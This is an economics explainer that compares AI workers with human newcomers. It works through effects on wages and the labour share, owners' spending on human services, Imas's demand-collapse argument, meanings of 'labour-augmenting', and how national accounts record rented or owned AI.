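If AI workers resemble people, the closest precedent might be a rise in the number of workers, for example through immigration. Trammell, writing for Forethought, compares the owners of machines that can do everything to the world's non-Italians. Non-Italians together earn more than Italians because there are more of them, but this does not make Italians poor.

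The table compares adding 10 per cent more workers with adding AI that does the same amount of work. It assumes a Cobb–Douglas economy where people's wages start at two-thirds of income. Results are given first for a fixed stock of buildings and equipment, then after that stock has also grown by 10 per cent.

| Change | Pay of existing workers | All wage income | Labour share (66.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
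| More people, buildings fixed | −3.1% | +6.6% | 66.7% |
| AI workers, buildings fixed | −3.1% | −3.1% | 60.6% |
| More people, buildings grow | 0 | +10% | 66.7% |
| AI workers, buildings grow | 0 | 0 | 60.6% |

Existing workers fare the same whether the newcomers are people or AI. The difference is that new human workers keep and spend their wages, while the earnings from AI go to its owners.

The supply of AI workers also responds to pay differently from the supply of human workers. High wages may attract migrants, but employers can't manufacture more people. As long as an AI worker earns more than it costs, someone has a reason to build another, so the pay of people who compete with it keeps falling towards that cost.

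The owners' spending matters most if some services have to come from a person. Suppose 1,000 people earn $100 a day. An AI worker also earns $100 a day and can do everything except those services. Workers spend 30 per cent of their income on the services, and owners of AI spend 10 per cent. Buildings and equipment grow as needed. At the start, 300 people provide the services and 700 do other work.

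If 7,000 more people arrive, 2,400 of the 8,000 provide such services and everyone still earns $100. If 7,000 AI workers arrive instead, their owners' spending creates another 700 service jobs, which is just enough to employ everyone. Any further AI raises pay, which reaches $200 a day with 14,000 AI workers. AI workers can therefore be better than human newcomers for the people already there, because their owners spend money on services and the AI workers don't compete for the service jobs. But if the owners spent nothing on services provided by people, pay would stay at $100 however much AI they had.

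The example assumes that owners spend or invest the rest of their income. Alex Imas questions that assumption in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asking who would buy the extra output if wages collapsed and whether firms that expected weak demand would keep investing. Imas starts from an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where people live on fish and coconuts. If machines did all the work and the workers had no income, the ten owners could eat only a limited amount of fish.

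The island's output would then shrink, unless the owners wanted other things, such as boats, bigger houses or more machines. In a large economy they probably would, and companies are already borrowing heavily to build data centres. The danger of shrinking output is greatest if investment stops before owners find new uses for their income. Workers who still had jobs could then lose them because of weak sales, even where AI could not do their work.

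### Two meanings of "augmenting"

Huang forecasts that AI will augment every job, but growth theorists use "augment" differently. In their models, technical change is "labour-augmenting" if it has the same effect on output as more hours of work. They write output as Y = F(K, AL), where K is capital, L is hours of work and A is how much each hour counts for. If A rises by 10 per cent, the economy produces as much as if it had 10 per cent more hours.

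Technology can be labour-augmenting in the economist's sense whether or not a person works alongside it. If an AI system sorts a clerk's invoices without supervision and the clerk then handles twice as many accounts, the sorting would count as automation in Anthropic's index, but an economist who looked only at the firm's totals might record labour-augmenting progress.

Labour-augmenting change does not always raise pay at first either. If capital receives a third of income and does not grow, and σ between capital and labour is 0.6, a 10 per cent rise in A raises pay by 4.2 per cent and lowers labour's share by about 2 per cent. If σ is 0.3, the average Gechert and colleagues find after their corrections, the same rise in A lowers pay by 1.8 per cent. Workers get more done, but the stock of machines has not grown to match, so each piece of work is worth less. Once capital has also grown by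 10 per cent, pay is 10 per cent higher in both cases.

"Augmentation" has a narrower meaning in the post-labour model. Its "augmentation capability" raises people's productivity only in the tasks where they are still essential, which is close to what Huang means. Growiec and colleagues argue that even the growth theorists' term is out of date. When people did all the thinking, better instructions augmented only labour. Now those instructions can also go into a program, so they multiply AI's contribution as well as people's.

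### How statisticians record an AI worker

Statisticians treat AI as software and therefore as capital. According to IMF slides from November 2024, experts endorsed an optional line that would show AI separately from other software in the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies.

The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records a comment that the draft chapter on digitalisation did not mention AI services. The proposed fix was to add a few words to the passage on cloud computing, which would group an AI worker that a firm rents with rented storage space.

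Whether a firm rents or owns its AI affects the labour share that statisticians measure. Suppose a firm has sales of $1 million a year, a wage bill of $500,000 and no purchases from other firms. It then replaces staff who earned $200,000 with AI costing $120,000 a year, of which $20,000 is pay for technicians and $100,000 is for chips and software. Value added, the income that the firm's workers and owners share, is sales minus what the firm buys from others for current use.

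| Arrangement | Value added | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| Firm owns its AI | $1,000,000 | $320,000 | 32% |
| Firm buys AI services | $880,000 | $300,000 | 34% |
| The AI supplier | $120,000 | $20,000 | 17% |
| Firm and supplier together | $1,000,000 | $320,000 | 32% |

The firm loses the same staff in each case, but when it buys the service, part of the fall in the labour share shows up in the supplier's industry. Studies that infer automation from each industry's labour share, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's does, would therefore understate automation among the firms that buy AI. This problem affects the record low in the US labour share less, because that measure covers the whole non-farm business sector, so purchases between American firms cancel out.

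Depreciation also affects the combined labour share. If $80,000 of the yearly cost is chips and software losing their value, that money is not income the owners can spend. Subtracting it from value added raises the share from 32 to 35 per cent.

Recording AI as labour would not help. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier post pointed out that in an economy with a hundred AI workers for every person, unemployment could be 1 per cent even if every person were out of work. In the example, counting the $100,000 for chips and software as wages would raise the labour share to 42 per cent without making any household better off.

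If the supplier is abroad, the $120,000 would not count towards national output, and the country's recorded labour share would be 34 per cent, higher than in a country whose firms own their AI. But the importing country would lose $200,000 in wages, compared with $180,000 in the other, because the technicians' jobs would also be abroad.
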